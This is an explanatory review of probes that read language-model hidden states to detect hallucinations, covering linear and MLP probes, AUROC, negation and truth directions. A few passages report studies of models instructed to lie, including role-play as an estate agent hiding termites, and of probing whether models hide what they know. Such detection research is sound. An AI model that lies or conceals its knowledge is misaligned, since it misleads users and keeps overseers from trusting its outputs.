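# Truthfulness classifiers for detecting hallucinations in language models: what simple probes can and cannot capture

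## Hallucinations, hidden states and the classifiers that read them

A truthfulness classifier is a small model that takes the internal activations of a large language model as input and estimates whether the language model's answer is true. Language models generate text by predicting one piece after another, and the text is just as fluent when its content is wrong. Researchers call such wrong content hallucination. Checking an answer against outside sources takes time and often a second model. Obtaining the activations takes almost no extra computation, because the language model already computes them to generate the answer. Since 2023, many researchers have tried to use them to estimate whether an answer is true.

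### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is content in a model's answer that is false about the world or unsupported by the text supplied with the question. *HAD* (2025), a paper on models built to detect hallucinations, gives nearly the same definition but also requires the output to look credible.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of factual hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

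Suppose a user pastes in a news article and asks for a summary, and the summary gives the mayor's age, which the article never mentions. Even if the age is right, it is a contextual hallucination because nothing in the article supports it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the terms factuality and faithfulness to distinguish the two kinds of hallucination. A detector needs information about the world to check the birthday, but it can check the mayor's age just by comparing the summary with the article the model has just read.

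Researchers' definitions of "hallucination" vary a good deal. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, count every error as a hallucination, including bias and faulty reasoning. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), other researchers use the word only for a mismatch with the evidence the model should have used, and treat factuality separately. So two papers on "hallucination detection" may have tested quite different things.

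### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, each token has a list of numbers, called its hidden state, that represents the text up to that token. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model used in the early experiments, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. A twenty-token answer therefore produces 640 hidden states.

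In the standard design, each layer adds the outputs of an attention module and a small neural network to the hidden state. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) gives the equation. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens but not later ones, and the small network works on one token at a time. The hidden state at the end of a sentence can therefore reflect everything that came before the sentence, and the same words will generally produce different hidden states after two different documents. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

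### Linear probes and MLP probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states while they leave the language model itself unchanged. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w the list of weights, b the constant and σ the sigmoid function. If the label 1 stands for "hallucinated", p is the estimated probability of a hallucination. Training, usually by logistic regression, adjusts w and b so that hallucinated examples get a high p and true ones a low p.

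In a simplified example, the hidden state has only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are w = (0.8, 0.5, −1.2), and b = −0.1. The products are 1.6, −0.5 and −0.6, which sum to 0.5. Adding b gives 0.4, and σ(0.4) is about 0.60, so a probe with a threshold of 0.5 flags the answer. A second answer with h = (0.5, 1, 1.5) comes to 0.4 + 0.5 − 1.8 − 0.1 = −1, and σ(−1) is about 0.27, so it passes. The points where the total is zero form a flat plane, with the flagged answers on one side of it. The arithmetic is the same with 4,096 numbers, and in *Grounding Probes* (2026) it takes under half a millisecond.

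An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe puts one or more layers of simple units between the hidden state and the score. For example, one unit might compute u₁ = max(0, h₁ − h₃) and another u₂ = max(0, h₂ + h₃), with a score of σ(u₁ + 2u₂ − 1). For the first hidden state above, u₁ = 1.5 and u₂ = 0, so the score is σ(0.5), about 0.62. Raising h₂ from −1 to −0.6 doesn't change the score, because h₂ + h₃ is still negative, but raising it to 0 increases the score to about 0.82. In a linear probe, a change in h₂ always moves the total at the same rate, so the probe can't bend its boundary as an MLP probe can, which some patterns require.

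The extra freedom makes a probe's success weaker evidence of what the language model had computed. *Grounding Probes* points out that a linear probe recovers only what the hidden states already encode linearly, whereas a multilayer probe can compute the target itself.

### Scoring a probe

Detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random hallucinated case above a random true one. For example, a probe might give two hallucinated answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three true answers scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a true one, and the hallucinated answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

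AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five leaves it at 0.83, but a threshold of 0.5 then flags nothing. A detector can therefore rank well and still classify poorly at a given threshold, which happens in practice more often than one might expect.

### Where a probe reads, and whose answers

A probe reads one hidden state, but a model produces hundreds while writing an answer, so researchers have to choose which to use. Orgad and colleagues compared three positions on trivia questions answered by Mistral-7B-Instruct. A linear probe reached 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, and 0.71 at the last token of the full answer. It reached 0.85 at the last token of the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. With Llama 3 8B, the three figures were much closer, at 0.77, 0.81 and 0.83.

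A probe applied before the model answers can estimate only whether the model tends to get such a question right, so it gives the same score to two runs even if one answer is correct and the other is wrong. For long answers with many claims, it makes more sense to score every token as it appears. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, mention linear probes from 2025 that detect false entities in real time. *Grounding Probes* instead averages the hidden states over the whole answer. It leaves out the question and the source passage because faithful and unfaithful answers to the same question share those tokens. Mrykhin and Malykh typically found the best layer to probe between the middle and the end of the network.

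Experiments also differ in who wrote the answers. In paired data, each question comes with a true and a false answer written in advance, and the model only reads them. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) uses paired data and reads the last token of each sequence. In free generation, the model writes its own answer and the experimenters label it afterwards, as Orgad and colleagues did by comparing each answer with a reference. Paired data are cleaner and easier to balance but, as *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) notes, a deployed system has no such labelled pairs.

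### True statements, correct answers and lies

Most later work starts from SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), a classifier that Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. It is an MLP probe, with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, that reads the hidden state at a sentence's final word. Lee and colleagues incorrectly describe it as a logistic regression. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on 6,084 short statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they made the false statements by taking a value from another row of a table. For example, they gave hydrogen the atomic number 34.

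They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, to keep it from relying on what it had learned about one subject. At the best of five layers, its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, on test sets where guessing gives about 50%. Prompting OPT-6.7B to judge whether statements were true, with a few worked examples, gave 54%.

These experiments test whether a probe can tell if a statement the model *reads* is true. Azaria and Mitchell also tested probes on the model's *own* statements, using 245 sentences that OPT had written and three people had checked. The best accuracy fell to 64%. The AUROC for the same layer was 0.76, though, so the low accuracy was partly due to the threshold. The probe called about 70% of the sentences true when fewer than half were. With a stricter threshold, fitted on 30% of the sentences, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

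Lying is a third matter. The SAPLMA paper refers to lying in its title, but none of the labels in its data marks a lie. Huan and colleagues use the word only for falsehoods that a model is instructed or given an incentive to produce, on questions it can otherwise answer. In one test they told Llama 3.1 8B to lie about the capital of Australia, and the middle layers already showed "Sydney" and "Melbourne" as candidates before the reply began. A wrong birthday need not come from a similar process. The model may not contain the right date at all, and there is no particular reason to expect a detector trained on instructed lies to catch the error.

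Even with the right labels, a probe may track something correlated with its target instead of the target itself. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained truth probes on plain true and false statements, and acknowledges that they may track coherence or likelihood. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) asked each model, after it answered, whether its answer was correct, in order to separate correctness from the model's own judgement. The two usually agreed, but where they conflicted, directions fitted to correctness labels often ranked wrong answers that the model judged correct above right answers that it judged incorrect.

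### When the probe and the answer disagree

A probe that only repeated the model's stated answer would be of little use. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where the two disagree. Asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, a language model gave "yes" a 70% probability, while a linear probe on its hidden states gave a 90% probability that this answer was wrong. Across three sets of questions and two models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, the probes were always more accurate than the models' own answers. The margin ranged from under one percentage point on BoolQ, which contains yes-no questions from web searches, to about twenty on CREAK, which contains true and false claims written by crowd workers.

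Liu and colleagues looked for cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model's stated answer confidently wrong, which would suggest that the model was hiding what it knew. They found a significant number only on CREAK. When the probe and the answer disagreed, usually at least one of them had low confidence. Sometimes the two did well on different questions, and a weighted blend then beat both. On science questions, GPT-J's answers scored 84.1%, the probe 88.6% and the blend 90.5%.

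Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced a more extreme case to a more mundane cause, a misplaced decision threshold. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logical conclusions to verify, half of them invalid. It answered YES every time. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, on forms of argument absent from its training. The difference between the model's own scores for YES and NO gave an AUROC of 0.89 without a probe, but that difference was always on the YES side of the threshold. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8B version of the model, the probe's AUROC advantage over the raw scores shrank to 0.008.

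This was a synthetic task, and the result does not hold everywhere. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* reports scores of 0.80 to 0.94 for probes and only 0.44 to 0.64 for methods that use the model's output. The model gives these misconceptions high probability, so its output probabilities don't help detect them. The paper found the probes' advantage only on that kind of question. Orgad and colleagues saw gains elsewhere when they used a probe to choose among thirty sampled answers to the same question. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on some types of error, mainly where the model showed no consistent tendency to give the right answer. A fair test should therefore compare a probe with both the output probabilities and the final word of the answer.

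### From SAPLMA to the probes of 2026

SAPLMA was non-linear, but by the end of 2023 Liu and colleagues were using a linear probe. In 2024 Orgad and colleagues moved the probe to the exact answer and found that probes trained on one task often failed on others. More elaborate detectors followed, such as HaloScope (2024), which learns from unlabelled answers, and ICR Probe (2025), which tracks changes across layers. In 2026, research partly returned to simpler classifiers. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that linear and MLP probes differ by at most 0.01 AUROC in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Lee and colleagues found that logistic regression matched or beat twelve alternative designs on paired data. Mrykhin and Malykh keep the linear classifier but train a few extra input vectors that change the hidden states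 it reads.

These results leave two questions open. The first is whether a linear classifier is enough, since the same sentence can be right in one context and wrong in another. The second is how biased training data, or unequal numbers of true and hallucinated examples, affect a classifier's performance on new material. A poor score alone cannot settle either question, because it can have four causes: the hidden states may lack the information, the boundary may have the wrong form, there may be too few examples, or the training data may not distinguish truth from another feature that accompanies it.

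## What a linear classifier can express, with negation as the test

A few more experiments can usually tell apart the four causes of a poor score. One cause is that the hidden states lack the information, in which case no classifier can separate true statements from false ones, however flexible it is and however many examples it gets. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created this case deliberately by giving Llama-3.1-8B random weights, then trained four kinds of probe on statements about the classes of animals. The AUROC on held-out statements was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four probes with the real weights. A single failed probe is much weaker evidence that the information is missing, since it may be at another layer or token.

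A linear probe can fail because the hidden states of true and false statements differ in a way that no flat boundary can separate. In that case, an MLP probe does clearly better on the same examples. A probe can also fail because it has too few training examples. It then fits those examples but fails on new statements of the same kind, and training it on more examples improves it.

Ambiguous training data are harder to notice, because the probe also does well on new statements of the same kind. It fails only on statements of a different kind, and adding more training data of the original kind doesn't help. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares this to a classifier trained on pictures of cows only on grass and camels only on sand. The classifier may learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal, and then it will label a cow on sand as a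 camel.

Negation is a convenient test of what a linear classifier can express. Adding "not" reverses the truth of a statement but doesn't change the knowledge needed to judge it. If a probe works on "Paris is in France" and fails on "Paris is not in Australia", a gap in the model's knowledge of geography is unlikely to be the cause.

### Negation in numbers

A statement's polarity is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it contains a "not". Suppose one number in the hidden state encodes truth (+1 for true, −1 for false) and another encodes truth multiplied by polarity.

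| Statement | Truth | Truth × polarity | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The product is the truth value of the claim with any "not" removed, so "Paris is not in Australia" gets −1 because "Paris is in Australia" is false.

Suppose we train a linear probe on affirmative statements only, with weight w₁ on truth, w₂ on the product and no constant. True statements lie at (1, 1) and score w₁ + w₂, while false ones lie at (−1, −1) and score −(w₁ + w₂). Any weights with a positive sum therefore classify the training data perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and adding more affirmative statements would not rule any of them out. A true negated statement lies at (1, −1) and scores w₁ − w₂, so the weights (1, 0) get every negated statement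 right, (0, 1) gets every one wrong, and (1, 1) gives them all a score of zero.

One common training method sets the weights to the difference between the average true point and the average false point, which here is (2, 2). Logistic regression that starts from zero weights ends up with weights in the same direction. Both probes would then be guessing on negated statements. If the product varies twice as much as truth, a true affirmative statement lies at (1, 2), the difference becomes (2, 4), and a true negated statement at (1, −2) scores 2 − 8 = −6, so the probe labels every negated statement incorrectly. If truth varies twice as much instead, the score is +6 and the probe labels them correctly, although its training data were no better.

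Including negated statements removes the ambiguity. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the average true point is (1, 0) and the average false point is (−1, 0), because the products in the second coordinate cancel. The probe, which is still linear, then puts all its weight on truth.

A linear probe is too weak if we remove the truth axis and keep only the other two columns of the table. As (product, polarity) points, the true statements then lie at two opposite corners of a square, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the false ones lie at the other two, (−1, 1) and (1, −1). This is the XOR ("exclusive or") pattern, in which the answer depends on whether two features agree and neither feature helps alone.

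No straight line separates the true corners from the false ones. Let the score be ax + by + c, positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The two true corners require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. The two false corners require −a + b + c < 0 and a − b + c < 0, and adding these gives c < 0, which is a contradiction. A line can therefore classify at most three of the four corners correctly, but two non-linear units are enough to classify all four. With u₁ = max(0, x + y) and u₂ = max(0, −x − y), the score u₁ + u₂ − 1 is 1 at both true corners and −1 at both false ones.

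Those two units can belong to an MLP probe or to the language model itself, since each of the model's layers contains a small non-linear network. Suppose the hidden state at some layer encodes where Paris is and the presence of "not", but the model has not yet combined the two. A linear probe fails at that layer. If the next layer computes u₁ and u₂ and adds the result to the hidden state, truth has its own axis and a linear probe can read it.

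A linear probe can therefore detect a property that is a very non-linear function of the words, provided the network has already computed it. For example, a weighted sum of facts about its symbols can't determine whether "37 + 15 = 52" is correct. But Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that a linear probe could separate correct from incorrect one-step sums at layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

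### Why a perfect fit proves little

The square has only two dimensions, and a hidden state has thousands. That makes separation much easier, and a little too easy to be informative. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many ways of labelling a set of points a linear classifier can reproduce. For N points and a classifier with d adjustable weights, the number is

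C(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ]

The formula requires the points to be in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line. A line in the plane has three weights, counting the constant, so for four points the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that no line can produce are the XOR pattern and its reverse.

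When there are no more points than weights, the formula gives 2^N, which is every possible labelling. When there are twice as many points as weights, it gives exactly half of them. In high dimensions, the share of labellings that are separable drops abruptly from nearly all to nearly none as the number of points passes twice the number of weights.

Poulis and colleagues trained their probes on 700 to 1,400 statements, with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. If the hidden states are in general position, a linear probe could fit those statements perfectly even with random labels. The same is nearly certain for the 6,084 statements that Azaria and Mitchell collected for SAPLMA, since 6,084 is less than twice 4,096. In both cases, a perfect score on the training examples is therefore no evidence that a linear probe detects truth.

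Cover also calculated how often a new point is ambiguous, meaning that two planes both separate the training points correctly but one puts the new point on the true side and the other puts it on the false side. By his formula, about one new point in three is ambiguous when the labels are random, even with four training examples per weight.

Taken literally, this would rule out most of the probes in the literature, which work well on held-out statements because real labels aren't random. 37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, a page on a pattern-recognition site, explains why its author stopped using Cover's curves, after 25 years, to warn students against having more dimensions than examples. Similar objects usually belong to the same class, so most of the labellings that Cover counts never occur. The mathematics is right, but it describes a worst case. It does establish that a probe needs to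 be tested on statements it hasn't seen.

Even a held-out test can mislead if the probe has memorised something that recurs in the test data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a check for this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to label words with parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the internal states of ELMo, an earlier language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label from the same set of 45, so "cat" might always be 37 and "ran" always 10. Nothing in the language model can correspond to these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label, which works even on new sentences because most of their words also appear in the training data.

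A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. An MLP probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two tasks selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP. The MLP's extra tenth of a point on the real task is therefore poor evidence that the states contain something the linear probe missed. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

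The linear probe's 71.2% is also a reason for caution, because that probe memorised a good deal. A comparable control for a truth probe would give every city a random label and check whether the probe could learn the labels. Bao and colleagues used a model with random weights to address a related worry, that the probe itself creates the truth direction (a direction along which true and false statements separate). The probe could not create one from that model, at least on that small set of statements.

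Selectivity matters most when the goal is to learn what the language model has computed. In a hallucination detector, the probe can do some of the computing itself, but it shouldn't depend on words or sentence forms that happen to correlate with the label. Negation shows how easily a probe can come to depend on them.

### Levinstein and Herrmann's negated facts

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt SAPLMA on LLaMA 30B, which has 60 layers, and kept the best of ten probes for each test. After training on other topics, the probes classified 81 to 83% of statements about scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of these statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing, as about half the statements were true. Accuracy on negated statements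 about companies was between 43 and 56%.

An accuracy of 37%, unlike one of 50%, shows that the probes had picked up something related to truth in these sentences but tended to apply it in reverse, as the weights (0, 1) do in the worked example. The probes were MLPs and could have learned the curved boundary that XOR needs, but training didn't require it because the original statements contained few negations.

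Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably not found a representation of truth. The result does not establish this, because the remaining failure could come from the mix of training data or the choice of layer. The 550 negated statements made up only about 3% of the training data, which also included 10,000 statements about capitals, and all three layers they probed were among the last nine of the network.

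Their general argument holds up better. Training a probe requires statements with undisputed labels, and within such a set many other properties coincide with truth. Their examples include "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". A probe that had learned any of these would have done well on the original statements. Researchers can rule out some of these properties by adding data, but not all, because they cannot label the disputed statements that would rule out the rest.

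One way around this is to train without labels. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻ and asks only that the probe's two probabilities be coherent and confident. The quantity it minimises, averaged over all pairs, is

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small if the probabilities add up to one, and the second if one of them is close to zero. On LLaMA 30B, the CCS probes brought this quantity close to zero, but their accuracy stayed between 50 and 57% because they had learned to detect the word "not". At the last layer, they gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although only about half of each were true. A probe that gives 0.97 to every affirmative statement and 0.03 to every negated one makes the first term exactly zero and the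 second 0.0009. Burns and colleagues had foreseen this problem, so their method subtracts the average of each group before training, but the correction didn't work in this experiment.

Coherence is too weak a requirement to single out truth. For any property, such as being "true and commonly believed", the probability that a statement has it and the probability that the statement lacks it add up to one.

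### Two directions for truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with a model much like the worked example. They took true and false statements on six topics, added the negated versions, and approximated each hidden state at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B as

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

μ is the average hidden state for that set of statements, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is the polarity. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true whatever the polarity. The vector t_P also points from false to true for affirmative statements, but it points from true to false for negated ones. Ordinary least squares gives both vectors by minimizing the squared error over all statements.

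On topics left out of the fitting, t_G separated true from false statements with AUROCs close to 1, for both affirmative and negated statements. t_P had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements but close to 0 on negated ones.

The formula makes it easy to see what a probe learns from affirmative statements alone. With p = 1 it reduces to μ + τ(t_G + t_P), so the two directions only ever appear as a sum. For negated statements it becomes μ + τ(t_G − t_P). If the probe uses the sum as its weights, a true negated statement scores

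(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

above the average. The probe transfers to negated statements if t_G is the longer vector, fails completely if they are equally long, and inverts if t_P is longer.

Bürger and colleagues looked for further directions and found none of much importance. They averaged the hidden states for each topic, kind of sentence and truth value, and two directions accounted for over 60% of the variation among these averages. Adding German translations or statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a significant third direction. In the raw hidden states, the same two directions accounted for only about 10% of the variation, so most of what a hidden state contains is unrelated to truth.

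In another experiment, Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the hidden states and trained again. A new direction still separated true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Evidently some features correlate with truth only within one topic. They therefore used equal numbers of statements from each topic, for the same reason that one includes negations.

Their own classifier, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), reduces each hidden state to its position along t_G and along a direction that separates affirmative from negated sentences. It then fits a logistic regression to these two numbers, including polarity because the two kinds of sentence need slightly different thresholds. On unseen topics, TTPD reached 93.9% accuracy, and ordinary logistic regression trained on the same statements reached 94.6%. A plain linear probe therefore handled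 negation well when its training data included negated statements, which is the clearest evidence that the earlier failure came from the data and not from the form of the boundary.

The two classifiers did perform differently on text less like the training data. Bürger and colleagues had LLaMA3-8B-Instruct play roles such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem, and sorted the answers by hand. TTPD correctly classified 94% of the 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, while logistic regression correctly classified 79%.

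That result depended on the type of role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 responses in which models adopted personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed. The paper calls for training data that separate truth from the concepts that usually accompany it, as adding negated statements separates truth from polarity.

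### Larger models and later layers

Bao and colleagues suspected that the language model mattered more than the probe. In eight Llama models, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements only and tested them on the negated versions. Transfer failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and its chat version, but succeeded on four in both versions of Llama-2-13B and of Llama-3.1-8B. It succeeded on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the kind of probe made a negligible difference.

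Success here requires only an AUROC above 0.5. Even so, the trend is hard to attribute to the probes, since the probes and statements were the same each time. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation, and that TTPD's separate treatment of polarity should matter less as models improve. They also trained the probes on simple affirmative and negated statements in Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on compound statements. All four probes transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", although "or" was clearly harder on three topics.

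They probed each model at only one layer, however, so a smaller model may have the same consistent direction at a later layer. Poulis and colleagues probed every layer, and their results suggest that the choice of layer matters a great deal. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on new statements of that kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, but by the middle layers it worked on both kinds.

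An AUROC near 0 means an almost perfect ranking in the wrong order. The early probes must therefore be tracking whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". In the worked example, this feature is the product of truth and polarity. Poulis and colleagues instead take the score as a sign that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, but a probe that detected only polarity would have scored 0.5, because every statement in that test contains "not".

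The measured strengths of the two directions fit this interpretation. At layer 7, t_P accounts for about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G for about 10%. If these shares approximate the squared lengths, |t_G|² − |t_P|² is negative and the probe should invert, as it does. At layer 12 each accounts for about 33%, and by layer 16 t_G is stronger. Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there. Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of truth. Bao and colleagues also used layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, so their mixed result for that model may partly reflect measuring it midway through this shift.

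Further evidence indicates that models work out negation internally even when they answer wrongly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced the computation in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models partly suppress concepts related to the negated word, but mostly they build a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" favours liquids and solids. Attention in late layers then promotes simple shortcuts, and disabling the attention modules responsible greatly improved the answers.

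*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with versions further trained as assistants. In every model, probes could read the truth of statements almost perfectly, with or without negation. Several base models still answered poorly, and the further training fixed their answers. Those base models therefore already represented the information in linear form but did not use it in their answers.

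### Truth that takes several steps

Negation requires one extra operation after the model has retrieved a fact. Poulis and colleagues built harder tasks from the same knowledge about cities. One used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", another used five cities, and a third required two counts over six cities. They also wrote equations with one, two or three operations, with wrong answers that were off by at most ten.

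Probes could read truth in early layers for single facts, negations, pairs of facts joined by "and", and the two-city count, which a model can solve by checking both cities without counting. For longer lists and arithmetic, they could read it only in later layers. At layer 25, a probe trained on the five-city task had an AUROC of 0.82 on new examples of that task. The difficulty began with lists of three cities and increased little with longer lists.

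Transfer to these tasks was poor. A probe trained on the two-city count scored only 0.57 on the five-city count, while one trained on the five-city count itself scored 0.82. The information was therefore at least partly linearly readable, and the gap comes from two-city training data that didn't identify a direction valid for both counts. Similarly, a probe trained on two-step equations scored under 0.65 on three-step ones.

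The shortfall between 0.82 and 1 is harder to explain. A model of this size may not reliably complete the count before the end of the sentence, so the information may be missing. The model may also store the result in a non-linear form or across several tokens. Poulis and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, since they used only linear probes on the final token. The arithmetic probes had just 700 training examples each, so a shortage of data is also a real possibility. An MLP probe and a larger training set would help to distinguish between these explanations. The harder statements are also longer, and a probe could pick up on that difference.

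All four models in the study, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, had the same trouble with harder factual tasks. It is an open question whether much larger models have it too, or reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The result is a reason to be careful when using a probe to detect hallucinations in answers that depend on a calculation or a count, even if the probe is excellent on simple facts.

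### Instructions in the prompt

In most of these experiments, the model reads a statement without being asked whether it is true. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt that put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, negations and conjunctions, the truth directions found with and without the question were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers. Probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy at some layers when the question was present, and on the counting tasks the loss was large across all layers. Different wordings of the question led to very similar directions.

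The question also helped some probes generalize. A probe trained on two-step equations transferred only weakly to simple facts without the question, but with it the average AUROC on facts, negations and conjunctions was 0.96. For one-step equations, the average rose from 0.96 to 1.0. The question did not help on the counting tasks, where a probe trained on simple facts still failed.

Extra words alone could not explain the improvement. Poulis and colleagues replaced the question with "Green table running bright" and with "Read the following sentence", and both shifted the direction somewhat without improving transfer. When they kept the question but dropped the closing "Answer:", the direction went back to nearly what it had been for bare statements. Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference. A probe's weights are therefore specific to a prompt as well as to a model and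 layer, and anyone who changes the prompt should test the probe again.

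## Whether the hallucination signal is linear

Negation tests of linear probes use sentences written for the purpose. Hallucinated answers are more varied, and Lee and colleagues make the most detailed case that a linear probe is enough for them too. They argue that the hidden states of hallucinated and true answers differ mainly in their averages, that a classifier can improve on the difference between the averages only by handling noise better, which a linear classifier can do, and that a curved boundary adds nothing. If this also holds for the answers a detector checks in practice, there is little reason to build anything more complicated.

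Lee and colleagues tested the argument on three base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used three paired datasets: TruthfulQA with 4,135 examples, the dialogue part of the hallucination benchmark HaluEval with 20,000, and FaithDial, a set of information-seeking conversations, with 5,848. For each of the nine combinations, they trained on four fifths of the examples and tested on the rest, rotating until every example had been in the test set once. The averages over the nine combinations were:

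| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean shift alone | 0.834 |
| Mean shift and four further directions | 0.891 |
| Linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without regularisation | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with regularisation | 0.952 |
| MLP probe | 0.952 |
| Mean shift removed | 0.499 |

### The mean shift

The mean shift, δ, is the average hidden state of the hallucinated cases minus that of the true cases. A detector that uses δ as its weights had an AUROC of 0.834.

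That figure fits the distance between the two groups. Lee and colleagues report that along δ the averages are typically 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart, a quantity known as Cohen's d. Suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The difference between a random hallucinated score and a random true score then follows a bell curve too, with mean d and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

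AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For d = 1.2 the formula gives Φ(0.85), about 0.80, and for d = 1.6 it gives Φ(1.13), about 0.87. The nine measured scores span the same range. Even at 0.87, the detector puts about one pair in eight in the wrong order.

The predicted and measured scores match more closely on some datasets than on others. For Llama on HaluEval, d is 1.63, which predicts a score of 0.88, and the measured score is 0.87. On TruthfulQA, d is slightly higher at 1.68, but the measured score is only 0.815. The small size of TruthfulQA, the smallest of the three datasets, may have inflated d, because a direction estimated from few examples separates those examples better than new ones.

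When Lee and colleagues removed the mean shift δ from the hidden states, the AUROC fell to 0.499. They take this as evidence that the shift is necessary for detection, but with logistic regression the same thing would happen on any data. Removing δ makes the two class averages identical in the training set. When all the weights are zero, the gradient of the training loss is proportional to the difference between these averages, so it is also zero. Because the loss is convex, zero weights are then the best solution, and a probe that starts there stays there and gives every answer the same score.

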